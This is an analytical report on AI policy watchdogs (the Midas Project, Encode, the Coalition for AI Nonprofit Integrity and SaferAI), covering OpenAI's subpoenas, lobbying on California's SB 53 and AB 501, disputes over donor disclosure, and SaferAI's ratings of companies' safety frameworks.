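In June the journalist Taylor Lorenz and the Midas Project reported on a wider network of anonymous accounts. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* describes personal attacks on lawmakers and advocates, and memes that used pictures of people with Down syndrome to mock the industry's critics. It says people connected to Leading the Future had ties to the accounts, and that the posts were spread almost exclusively by the PAC's affiliates, including its co-leader Josh Vlasto, and by Jason Kwon of OpenAI.

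According to the newsletter's headline, Leading the Future funded the accounts, but the text describes only ties and amplification. Sharing a post shows approval or carelessness, but it doesn't show who paid for it. The Tech Oversight Project is also an ally of the Midas Project, having released The OpenAI Files with it, so its summary is not independent confirmation.

OpenAI has tried to separate itself from the PAC. Some weeks before the report, the company's chief political strategist, Chris Lehane, told reporters, "That's not OpenAI." The Tech Oversight Project replied that Lehane had conceived the PAC and Brockman had helped fund it. Lehane is right that a company is legally distinct from a PAC its president funds, but it is still reasonable to expect OpenAI's leaders to have influence over the PAC.

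### Which companies the group criticizes

Seven of the twelve projects below are about OpenAI or a PAC linked to its leaders. The list leaves out shorter articles and social media posts.

| Project | Year | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign for tests of dangerous capabilities | 2024 | An AI coding startup |
| Petition about safety and nonprofit control | 2024 | OpenAI |
| Joint campaign on political deepfakes | 2024 | Social media companies |
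| Platform tracking changes to safety policies | 2024 | Several AI developers |
| Seoul Tracker | 2025 | Sixteen companies |
| The OpenAI Files | 2025 | OpenAI |
| Open letter on the restructuring | 2025 | OpenAI |
| Influencers opposing a chip-export bill | 2026 | Political influencers |
| GPT-5.3-Codex complaint | 2026 | OpenAI |
| The Wire by Acutus | 2026 | A news site with possible links to Leading the Future |
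| Anonymous accounts | 2026 | People connected to Leading the Future |
| Missing risk tiers | 2026 | OpenAI |

None of these projects singles out Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, though the Seoul Tracker did fault Meta and xAI, among others. Johnston has also said that Musk runs xAI so badly that it makes OpenAI look "saintly in comparison", which is hard to reconcile with the theory that Musk was behind the group.

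Tallinn's stake in Anthropic raises the opposite suspicion, that the Midas Project concentrates on OpenAI to please a funder who owns part of OpenAI's main rival. The timing counts against this, because when Johnston described the 2024 petition against OpenAI, the group still relied mainly on individual donations and was waiting for its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A funder might still have liked the group because of its focus on OpenAI.

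OpenAI also gave a watchdog more to write about than its rivals did. It tried to change its legal structure, subpoenaed its critics and had the worst known security incident in the industry. The subpoenas may have sharpened Johnston's interest in the company, but they can't explain two years of work on OpenAI because they arrived halfway through.

A better check would be to apply the September test to Anthropic, which must also follow its published framework under SB 53. The Midas Project could list every assessment Anthropic has promised to publish and look for each one in the documents for Anthropic's latest models, as it did with OpenAI's risk tiers.

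## Encode and the subpoena over a California bill

Encode tries to get new rules passed, while the Midas Project checks companies against existing ones. In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, meaning it helps develop the text and argues for it while a legislator carries it through the legislature. Encode sponsored Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53, and The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* credits Encode with helping to draft the bill. A year earlier, Encode had co-sponsored SB 1047, which the governor vetoed.

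Johnston's files as a monitor could have identified his sources. Encode was sponsoring a bill that OpenAI was trying to change, so Encode's private messages could also have shown which parts of the bill it would give up in a negotiation.

### The brief in Musk's lawsuit

On December 26, 2024, OpenAI published a plan to move control of its operations from its nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The next day, Encode asked the court for permission to file an amicus brief against the plan. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supported only the part of Musk's request that would have stopped the restructuring.

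When an injunction would affect people outside the case, a judge has to consider the public interest. Encode argued that this injunction would affect everybody, relying mostly on OpenAI's own words. Sam Altman had signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI also said it was building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, which it expected to transform society.

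Encode's central argument was about what directors legally owe the public. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware charity, so its directors must advance its charitable purpose of safe AI that benefits humanity. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation only have to balance the public benefit against other interests, and they owe the public no duty it could enforce.

The brief named two safeguards that might disappear. OpenAI's charter promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Encode doubted that a company seeking returns for investors could legally keep this promise. The other safeguard was the nonprofit board's power to cancel all the investors' equity if safety required it, which Altman had described in a 2022 text message.

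Finally, Encode argued that control over AGI was itself a charitable asset and that no buyer could pay enough for it. OpenAI had warned investors that money might not play the same role once AGI existed, so Encode asked what sum could compensate the nonprofit for giving up control. This argument depends on OpenAI's boldest predictions being right. If AGI is a long way off, control of the company is very valuable but still has a price. The argument about directors' duties holds whether or not AGI is near.

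OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer and co-defendant, did not consent to the brief, and Microsoft filed an opposition, according to a list of court papers published by Law360. The court accepted it anyway, as *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* notes. Acceptance meant only that the judge would consider Encode's arguments, but it was not automatic. She later rejected a brief from former OpenAI employees because its factual claims did not help her with the legal questions then before her.

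The judge denied Musk's request for an injunction on a point that Encode had not addressed. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she thought it was "a toss-up" whether Musk and OpenAI had ever had a charitable trust, a binding commitment to use money for a charitable purpose. She offered an early trial because of the public interest, a reason close to Encode's argument. But Delaware's attorney general had also filed a brief, so it is hard to say how much Encode contributed to that offer.

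### The request for everything on SB 53

The two subpoenas that arrived in early August 2025 covered different documents. In an X thread that thezvi reprints, Nathan Calvin objected most to the one the deputy brought to his home, which he said covered his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. The text that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published fits this account. It repeatedly refers to "You or ENCODE", which suggests that "You" was Calvin himself.

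The request for everything on SB 53 also covered any coordination with Musk over the bill. The lawyers introduced this part with the word "including", so it was an example of what they wanted and did not limit the request. If they had asked only about Musk, Encode could have answered in a sentence. The request would have been nearly as broad without the word "all", so Kwon's complaint about critics who focused on that word does not address how broad the request was.

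thezvi points out a further problem. SB 53 protects employees of AI companies who report risks, and the people who discussed it with Encode probably included current and former OpenAI staff. A complete answer might have told OpenAI which of its own people had helped a group seeking protections for whistleblowers.

### Comparing the two explanations with the dates

Kwon called the subpoena a routine response to Encode's part in the lawsuit, while Calvin called the lawsuit a pretext for intimidation during the debate over SB 53.

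| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 26, 2024 | OpenAI publishes its restructuring plan |
| December 27, 2024 | Encode asks to file its brief |
| March 2025 | The judge denies the injunction |
| May 2025 | OpenAI drops its original plan |
| Early August 2025 | OpenAI subpoenas Encode and Calvin |
| Early September 2025 | OpenAI's letter to the governor about SB 53 becomes public |
| Late September 2025 | The governor signs SB 53 |
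| October 10, 2025 | Calvin publishes his thread |

The subpoenas came more than seven months after Encode's brief and about five months after the judge ruled on the injunction the brief concerned. By then the brief had little bearing on the case, which weakens Kwon's claim that the subpoena was a routine response to it. However, OpenAI had since countersued Musk and had a new reason to look for his allies, so the delay alone doesn't show bad faith.

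Kwon also thought it odd for a safety group to side with Musk, but Encode (2024) had given its reasons when it announced the brief. It published supporting statements from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Both feared OpenAI's nonprofit would lose its power to put safety first. OpenAI could disagree with Encode's reasons, but they were public and did not involve Musk's money.

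The dates fit Calvin's account better, since the demand arrived while SB 53 was under negotiation. But OpenAI's subpoena to the Midas Project did not mention the bill, which suggests that the restructuring and Musk were bigger reasons for the subpoenas.

### OpenAI's letter to the governor

Kwon's claim that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" is harder to accept. OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom's office while the bill was under negotiation, and a former AI policy researcher posted the letter on X in early September. Goldman reports that OpenAI wanted California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a US federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice.

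Since OpenAI had already signed the EU code, it would probably have qualified for the exemption it was proposing.

Calvin described the letter as an attempt to gut the bill. That may be too strong, because a company that followed the EU code would still have had safety duties. But California could not have enforced those duties, and Californians might not have received the public reports that SB 53 requires.

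Kwon described OpenAI's involvement in the bill as "comments for harmonization with other standards". This gives OpenAI's justification for its proposal but omits what the proposal would have done. His statement may be true in the narrow sense that OpenAI asked for changes rather than a veto.

His denial also makes the document request harder to explain. OpenAI had little reason to demand Encode's discussions of how SB 53 would affect the company unless it objected to the bill, in which case the request looks like an attempt to learn about OpenAI's opponents' lobbying.

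OpenAI probably subpoenaed Encode because of the lawsuit, and its lawyers then included a request about SB 53, a bill the company was trying to change. This could have happened without anyone at OpenAI planning to frighten Calvin. The evidence doesn't show who added the request or whether the people lobbying on the bill knew about it. An internal message could settle that, but OpenAI has not published one.

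### What Encode answered, and why Calvin waited

Calvin told Goldman that Encode had refused to turn over any documents because Musk did not fund it. That reason applies to the questions about Musk, but not to the ones about other donors or SB 53. Kwon said Encode's lawyer refused some requests outright. Both accounts could be true if Encode had nothing from Musk and thought OpenAI had no right to the other documents.

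When the San Francisco Standard wrote about the subpoena in September, Calvin said only that the documents about Musk and Zuckerberg did not exist. He later told Goldman he had not wanted a fight between Encode and OpenAI to overshadow the bill's merits.

Calvin also spoke out because Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that the company had "worked to improve" SB 53. Calvin thought this claim bore no resemblance to what he had seen over the previous months.

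OpenAI therefore escaped criticism of its most controversial request for about two months, when it might have embarrassed the company most. Encode's silence was a kind of self-censorship, but Calvin describes it as a tactical choice, not fear of a lawsuit. A group that only published findings would have had less reason to wait. Encode had a bill to protect, and a public quarrel might have given legislators a reason to avoid the bill.

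Encode kept working on the bill after the subpoena, and Newsom signed it. But Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Sunny Gandhi, then Encode's vice president of political affairs, told Goldman that it was terrifying to have a company worth half a trillion dollars come after the group.

### What free lawyers were worth

Encode had three full-time employees in October 2025. Revanur was not one of them because she was still at college. OpenAI had personally subpoenaed Encode's general counsel, Calvin, who was also working on SB 53. Outside lawyers helped Encode respond for free, so Calvin did not have to do all the work himself.

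Calvin's estimate in Field's article put the savings as high as tens of thousands of dollars. Encode's federal lobbying report, published by the U.S. Senate (2025), lists $50,000 in expenses for April to June 2025. A legal bill of $25,000 would have equalled half of that.

The savings were largest when Encode most needed help. A lawyer who knows discovery can tell a small group that it may object without first searching every phone and inbox. Without that advice, a group might produce everything for fear of a penalty. If OpenAI had gone to court to enforce the demand, Encode's lawyers would have had to spend much more time on the case, and a free offer might not have covered it.

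### Encode's funders

Kwon was right that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. Michael Page had pointed to the funding information in Encode's brief, but there Encode stated only that nobody apart from itself and its lawyers had contributed money "intended to fund" the brief. A donor to Encode's general work would not appear in such a statement.

One such donor was the Future of Life Institute. Its grant notice, *Encode* (2025), lists $250,000 in general support and is dated February 1, 2025, five weeks after the brief. OpenAI named the institute in two of its requests.

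Musk's 2015 gift to the institute gave OpenAI only a weak link between him and Encode. The institute made its grant to Encode almost ten years later, and there is no sign that Musk had any say in it. The institute had also published the grant on its website months before the subpoena, so OpenAI could have found it without one.

As of August 2026, Encode's website listed seven institutional funders, along with individual donors it did not name. The seven include a fund for young people working on technology, the Heising-Simons Foundation, and the Archewell Foundation, which Prince Harry and his wife Meghan founded. Others are the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended $516,000 for Encode in its 2025 round.

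Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and "executives at top AI companies". This policy rules out a donation from Anthropic's chief executive, but not one from an Anthropic investor or non-executive employee. Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, has ties to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, whose grants to Encode total $766,000.

This is a real tie to an AI company's investor, but Encode's main legislative work would be a poor way to favour Anthropic, since SB 53 applies to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. The campaign against OpenAI's restructuring is more open to suspicion because it affected only OpenAI. But Encode based its objections on OpenAI's unusual promises as a charity, which Anthropic never made in the same form.

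Encode's total income is harder to establish than the identity of its donors. Its lobbying reports show expenses, not revenue, and federal reports exclude work on state bills such as SB 53. The $50,000 report covers subjects like military AI and a proposed block on state AI laws. Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation* lists $90,000 across three federal filings, which is probably a small part of the group's total spending.

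If each full-time employee cost $150,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, Encode's three employees in October 2025 would have cost $450,000 a year. The grant that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended would by itself have covered them for more than a year, or ten full-time employees for about four months.

The fund also listed Encode among groups that could use further donations, and finding those other donors would make it less dependent on Tallinn.

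### Growth and new laws in 2026

Encode's staff page listed seven people in May 2026 and ten by late August, when Gandhi was one of two co-executive directors. The group added a senior lawyer, a policy adviser and an operations associate that summer, so it probably wasn't shrinking under legal pressure, though some of the people listed may not work full-time.

One of Encode's staff, Seve Christian, had spent seven years working in California's legislature and was the lead legislative staffer on SB 53. Encode gained someone who knew the bill in detail and how it had been negotiated. Critics of lobbying would call the same hire by OpenAI a revolving door, and they could fairly raise that concern about Encode.

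It is unclear whether donations prompted by the subpoena helped fund this growth. Calvin's thread spread widely and may have attracted donors, but Encode has not published separate figures for gifts made in response to it. The Future of Life Institute's grant came before the subpoena. Encode probably also applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund before the subpoena, since the fund's grant rounds take at least six months. New donors may also have cared more about Encode's success with SB 53 than about its dispute with OpenAI.

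Encode also kept working on laws that bind OpenAI. It says it helped pass New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and Illinois's SB 315, which requires outside audits of their safety practices. Auditors could examine evidence that the Midas Project cannot see. But Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* notes that the Illinois audits check whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough.

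Encode also takes some credit for the outcome of OpenAI's restructuring, saying it helped preserve nonprofit governance and win more money for the OpenAI Foundation. The result moved toward what Encode wanted, since the nonprofit kept formal control. But two attorneys general and a large coalition were also pressing OpenAI, and the court had refused the injunction that Encode's brief supported.

Unwelcome attention continued too, as with the suspicious interview request that Calvin received from The Wire by Acutus.

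The next large dispute for Encode may be in Congress. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill under which licensed auditors would judge whether a developer's safety measures were adequate, a stronger check than the one in Illinois. The draft would also block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Encode helped build, and still runs, a coalition that opposed an earlier attempt to block state AI laws. Transformer reports that AI safety advocates disagree about whether the stronger audits would justify blocking state laws.

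## The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity and the dispute over its donors

The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) publicly disclosed less about its funding than Encode did, while promoting a bill that could have stopped OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI's demand to know who funds its critics is easier to defend in this case than in the others.

### A bill that would have bound only OpenAI

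The coalition was new in the spring of 2025. Tech Report says nonprofits, researchers and consumer advocates founded it, but doesn't name any of them. According to Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025), its president was Jeffrey Mark Gardner, and a lawyer at a well-known California firm acted as its agent in state filings. The coalition wanted OpenAI's assets, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, to keep serving nonprofit purposes.

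The coalition's main project was AB 501, a bill by California Assemblymember Diane Papan, a Democrat. The text did not mention OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025) explains that it covered "startup venture capital nonprofits" with at least $100 million in combined revenue over any five years. The bill would have barred these nonprofits from selling assets worth more than $100 million in total or becoming a business corporation or a public benefit corporation.

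Unlike SB 53, AB 501 would not have affected Anthropic or xAI, because neither company began as a nonprofit. Someone who owned shares in a competitor could therefore have gained from the bill.

On April 3, 2025, Papan replaced the bill's whole text with provisions on aircraft liens (creditors' claims on aircraft), as Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025) reported. Her district director told a local broadcaster that the policy was complex and needed more time and input, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*.

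Some of the bill's supporters suspected pressure from OpenAI. In *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeated, as a rumour, the claim that Sam Altman had called Papan just before the change. OpenAI had lobbyists in Sacramento by then, and KQED reports that it hired them to oppose bills regulating AI.

### What the coalition said about its money

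A few weeks after Papan rewrote the bill, Politico obtained a letter to the coalition from Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI who had been Governor Newsom's chief of staff. She asked for a meeting with Gardner and for the names of the group's funders. She also asked whether the coalition was working with Musk or anyone else.

Becky Warren, the coalition's spokesperson, replied through the press that Musk did not fund it and called it a "grassroots" organization. Its funders included Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, and the family of Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI engineer and whistleblower who died in 2024.

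That was a real disclosure, and neither funder had a publicly known stake in a competitor. But Warren did not say the list was complete and gave no amounts, so it was unclear how much of the budget came from Lessig. The group was also too new to have filed a Form 990.

Warren also mentioned support from Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun. LeCun worked for Meta at the time, so the coalition had at least one publicly known connection to an OpenAI competitor, though endorsing a campaign is different from funding it.

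### The evidence for a link to Musk

O'Leary's letter relied on her claim that several of the coalition's positions echoed "themes and language" in Musk's lawsuits and other efforts against OpenAI. This is weak evidence because many people besides Musk were arguing that a charity's assets should stay with the charity. More than 30 former OpenAI employees, several Nobel laureates and a group of nonprofits and labour organizations had also asked state officials to intervene.

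According to The Decoder's summary of a San Francisco Standard report, OpenAI also suspected a connection to Musk because the coalition's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, told the Standard that they had named the company after the street, which used to be Tesla Street, and that Musk knew nothing about it.

Their explanation is plausible, and the company's name was weak evidence. A billionaire trying to hide his support for a group would be unlikely to house its chair through a company named after his best-known business. Ownership records linking the company to one of his associates would have been worth investigating.

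The Balaji family had a more direct connection to Musk. He had publicly questioned the police finding that Balaji's death was a suicide, and the family had appealed to him to investigate. Asking for his help over a death in the family does not suggest that he gave money to the coalition, and Politico found no other definite sign of a link between Musk and the coalition.

### The complaint to California's regulator

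OpenAI first tried to subpoena the coalition about its funding and any ties to Musk. In July 2025, before serving Encode, it also filed a complaint with the California Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces state campaign finance and lobbying rules. O'Leary alleged "multiple violations of the Political Reform Act", according to KCMO Talk Radio's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk*.

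The Act requires groups that spend enough on influencing state legislation to report that spending. If the coalition ran a substantial campaign for AB 501 and failed to file the reports, OpenAI had a fair complaint whether or not Musk was involved. The commission was also a better place for that complaint than a lawsuit against Musk, because it could examine the coalition's lobbying directly. But lobbying reports mostly show how much a group spent and whom it paid, so even a ruling against the coalition might not have identified its donors.

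It is unclear whether the commission ever ruled on the complaint, so it remains an allegation.

### From a bill to a ballot measure

The coalition kept trying after losing AB 501. On December 1, 2025, about a month after OpenAI completed its restructuring, Suchir Balaji's mother, Poornima Ramarao, filed a ballot initiative for a new California law. Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)* names the coalition as the campaign's sponsor.

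The original text would have set up a state board to oversee research organizations that were or had been nonprofits and had more than $1 billion in assets. The board could have reversed conversions to for-profit status made since January 2024, including OpenAI's. Up to two seats would have gone to former employees of regulated organizations, and three to people who had written proposals on how such organizations could best fulfil their charitable missions, or to those people's representatives. Some of OpenAI's critics could therefore have regulated it.

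The proposal later changed. The official summary in the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026) describes a requirement that AI developers under the board's authority get approval before materially expanding their technology's capabilities. It does not mention reversing conversions. State analysts expected the oversight to cost millions to tens of millions of dollars a year, and possibly the low hundreds of millions, with most of this covered by fees and penalties on the regulated organizations.

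Ramarao had 180 days, until August 3, 2026, to collect 546,651 signatures, or about 3,000 a day. It is unclear whether she succeeded, or how active the coalition has been since. The state also had to verify the signatures by June 25 for the measure to reach the November 2026 ballot.

The change of method matters to the dispute over donors because a well-funded signature drive would have made public much of what O'Leary had asked for. Ballot campaigns on this scale usually spend millions of dollars paying people to collect signatures, and California requires committees that raise money for a measure to name all but their smallest donors.

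### O'Leary's argument in its strongest form

O'Leary accused OpenAI's critics of continuing to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when asked about their funding. She said OpenAI's main aim was transparency about who paid them and whether those people held "direct equity stakes in competitors". Her argument does not depend on Musk:

1. People with a stake in a competitor may secretly pay for criticism of a company.
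2. Readers and legislators need to know about that stake to judge the criticism.
3. Groups that criticize the company should therefore name their donors.

OpenAI's rivals had a motive to fund the coalition secretly. Musk had sued OpenAI and tried to buy it, and Meta had openly asked California's attorney general to stop the conversion. A secret gift to a small group would have cost far less than a lawsuit and looked more independent. Some money for AI safety comes from people who own part of a competitor, including Jaan Tallinn, who is open about his stake, so it was reasonable to ask whether the coalition had similar donors.

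Whether readers need to know who the donors are depends on the claim. Anyone could read AB 501 and decide whether large charities should be able to convert, and the answer would be the same even if Musk had written the bill. But Warren also said the group was grassroots, and the donors' identities are part of the evidence for or against that. A legislator might give more time to a bill with broad support than to one that a single investor was paying for, and she can't tell which it is from the bill's text.

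The argument is weakest where it moves from needing to know about a donor's stake to publishing every donor's name, because a name doesn't show what the person owns. The public knows that Lessig gave money to the coalition, but that doesn't show whether he has shares in an AI company, and investments in private companies are often confidential. A list of 200 names would expose many people with no stake, and a reader could easily overlook the one who had invested in xAI through a fund. A statement of the largest donors' relevant investments would be shorter and more useful for answering O'Leary's question.

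The size of a donation also matters. Readers would learn almost nothing from the name of an Anthropic shareholder who gave $50 to a group with a $500,000 budget, but if the same person gave $250,000, readers would have good reason to ask what else the group had chosen to investigate and what it had left alone.

### Donor privacy outside the courtroom

OpenAI cannot compel a critic to answer a letter like O'Leary's outside a lawsuit. Legislators could try to turn her argument into a general rule, but they would have to contend with *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, the 2021 ruling that struck down California's donor-list rule.

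The trial court in that case found that only five of about 540 state investigations over ten years had used the lists. The state had promised to keep the lists confidential but mistakenly posted nearly 2,000 of them on the attorney general's public website. The Supreme Court objected to California collecting donors' names from every charity in advance when it could have asked for them during an investigation. A law that made every nonprofit that criticizes a company publish its donors' names would have much the same flaw.

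The Supreme Court has treated lobbying and elections differently. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), it upheld a federal law requiring people paid to influence Congress to report who was paying them. The court reasoned that legislators can't properly judge the pressure on them if they don't know where it comes from, which is close to O'Leary's argument. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules for election advertising, while the court removed limits on corporate spending.

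A rule limited to people who give large sums to promote a bill or ballot measure would therefore have a much better chance in court than a rule for critics in general. It could have applied to the coalition's work on AB 501, but it would not cover the Midas Project's Seoul Tracker.

### Who would see the names

Donors to a group like the coalition have less to fear than the NAACP's members did in Alabama in the 1950s, but some could still lose a lot. A former OpenAI employee might worry about her remaining shares, especially after the 2024 scandal over departing employees' equity. A startup founder might depend on OpenAI's models. A Harvard professor with a long record of public advocacy is much safer, and if groups had to name every donor, they might end up with only donors like him.

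There is no public evidence that OpenAI has punished anyone for giving to the coalition. Fear of retaliation can still reduce donations, even if it turns out to be groundless, because donors have to decide whether to give before they know how the company will react.

O'Leary spoke of transparency, but in her letter she asked the coalition to disclose its funders to OpenAI. The company's later subpoenas also required recipients to send documents to its lawyers. If a critic gives the names only to OpenAI, the company can check whether Musk is among them, but readers and legislators learn nothing. OpenAI could then publish a damaging name, or stay silent if the list showed nothing wrong. Publishing the names avoids this problem but does not protect donors from the company.

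A neutral auditor could serve O'Leary's stated purpose better than either. The auditor could ask the coalition's largest donors about their investments and publicly report only whether any of them owned part of a competitor. This would cost money and depend on donors answering honestly, but Lessig's fellow donors would not have to reveal their names to OpenAI.

### What the AI industry's political groups disclose

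Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposes restrictive AI rules, has disclosed more about its donors than the coalition did because federal law requires it to. Election records show that Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm, an investor in OpenAI, gave a combined $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million.

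| Group | Donors it has named | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Lessig and the Balaji family, as examples | None |
| Encode | Seven institutions, but not individual donors | Some, through funders' own announcements |
| Leading the Future | Donors, in federal filings | Yes |

Safety advocates used this information to ask how Brockman's gift fitted with OpenAI's public calls for regulation, and OpenAI answered that the couple had given in a personal capacity. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman later told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction". The coalition's donors never faced similar questions about the size of their gifts.

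But some of the industry's political money is less visible. In *The Shell Game*, a critical post on a personal blog, Maio says Leading the Future has an attached 501(c)(4) nonprofit. If so, someone with a stake in OpenAI could fund political messages through it without the public knowing. O'Leary's argument applies equally to that money, because readers have the same reason to know when a company's investors are paying for its defence.

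OpenAI's answer about Brockman is also hard to reconcile with her argument. She wanted to know whether critics' backers owned part of a competitor, and hearing that they had donated in a personal capacity would not have satisfied her.

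## SaferAI as rater and adviser

SaferAI grades AI developers' safety frameworks and also advises some developers on theirs. Readers of its ratings would want to know which of the companies it grades are its clients, just as OpenAI's lawyer wanted to know whether donors to OpenAI's critics owned shares in a competitor.

### What the ratings measure

Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, released its first ratings in October 2024. Chow reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that Campos wanted to "fill a hole" until governments made their own assessments. For those first ratings, the researchers considered all the relevant documents a company had published, including research papers and system cards.

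In July 2025 SaferAI narrowed its ratings to companies' safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that a framework is a lasting commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company tried once. Counting every document could also favour companies that publish a lot.

The 65 criteria fall into four groups. Risk identification covers how a company looks for dangers, including ones nobody has identified yet. Risk analysis covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that a model had passed that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions, who checks them and what the company discloses to the public. SaferAI adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using a risk management framework that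 Campos and colleagues had published.

For each criterion, a researcher compares the framework with a checklist and gives one of seven scores.

| Score | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the criterion |
| 10% | A bare mention with almost no detail |
| 25% | Some information, but sparse |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
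| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, which it might express as economic damage for cyberattacks or as deaths for biological weapons. A company that says it "may consider" a measure scores lower than one that promises to take it.

SaferAI averages the criteria within each of four groups, weighting them by importance, and then gives the groups equal weight. Anthropic's group scores in the paper are 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent, which average 34.25 percent, or 34 percent after rounding.

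A single judgement makes little difference to a company's overall score. If a criterion made up a tenth of its group, raising its score from 25 to 50 percent would add 2.5 points to the group's score and about 0.6 to the overall score.

One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored governance. Two more then checked whether the first two had treated the companies consistently. SaferAI published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, more than 100,000 words in total, so a company that thinks it deserved a higher score can point to the exact passage it disputes.

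Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives credit for written commitments, whether or not the company keeps them or designs them well. A company could set its danger threshold so high that no model would ever reach it and still earn points for having one. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, even though it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, and that failure can't lower its rating.

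### The scores since 2024

The first edition scored six companies out of 5. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral AI "very weak", and gave xAI 0 because it had published almost nothing on risk management. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's own account of the method, defines "strong" as a score above 4.

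In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. Anthropic's earlier score of 2.2 out of 5 equals 44 percent, but the two scores are not comparable because SaferAI had by then stopped counting documents outside the frameworks.

The paper that followed in December covered twelve companies. These were the top five:

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
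|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

Microsoft and Amazon scored 18 percent, xAI and Nvidia 16, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. A company that adopted the best practices of all its competitors would have scored only 51 percent.

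SaferAI does not appear to have published a new edition in 2026. It updated the paper after February 2026, but only to note that Anthropic had replaced the policy SaferAI had scored.

### An unpaid director and few named funders

When SaferAI sought general support on Manifund, Campos was running it without a salary and living on other grants. Besides hiring researchers, SaferAI planned to use the next $300,000 to pay him a salary and to fund research assistants and more hours from part-time senior staff. Its leadership thought the organization could use more than €2 million in total.

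Campos directed SaferAI unpaid, which kept its costs down. But whoever supported him was in effect paying for SaferAI's director, and would not have appeared among its donors.

Adam Gleave, the grantmaker who praised SaferAI, committed about a quarter of his Manifund budget to it. He worried that its inexperienced leaders were trying to manage standards, ratings and policy advice at once. The team planned to explore a narrower focus over the next six months. By 2026 SaferAI was working in four areas and hiring for four positions, according to BlueDot Impact's event listing *Inside SaferAI*. Henry Papadatos had become executive director. Campos is now a board member, according to his OECD profile, *Siméon Campos*.

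SaferAI said only that it had several institutional and private funders from the AI safety field. Chow named its two main funders in 2024 as Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, and Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that helps entrepreneurs donate money.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $200,000 for SaferAI in 2025, plus $111,000 that depended on matching donations. The $200,000 would cover five months of payroll for an organization with six employees who cost $80,000 each a year. The fund's 2026 list, which adds Dustin Moskovitz as a second source of money, includes more than 100 grants but none for SaferAI. SaferAI may not have applied, may have been unsuccessful or may still be added to the list, but it could not count on the same grant two years in a row.

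### Helping to write G42's framework

In the August 2025 talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) said SaferAI advises governments and companies. As an example, he said, "we co-wrote the G42 risk management framework." G42 is an AI company based in Abu Dhabi.

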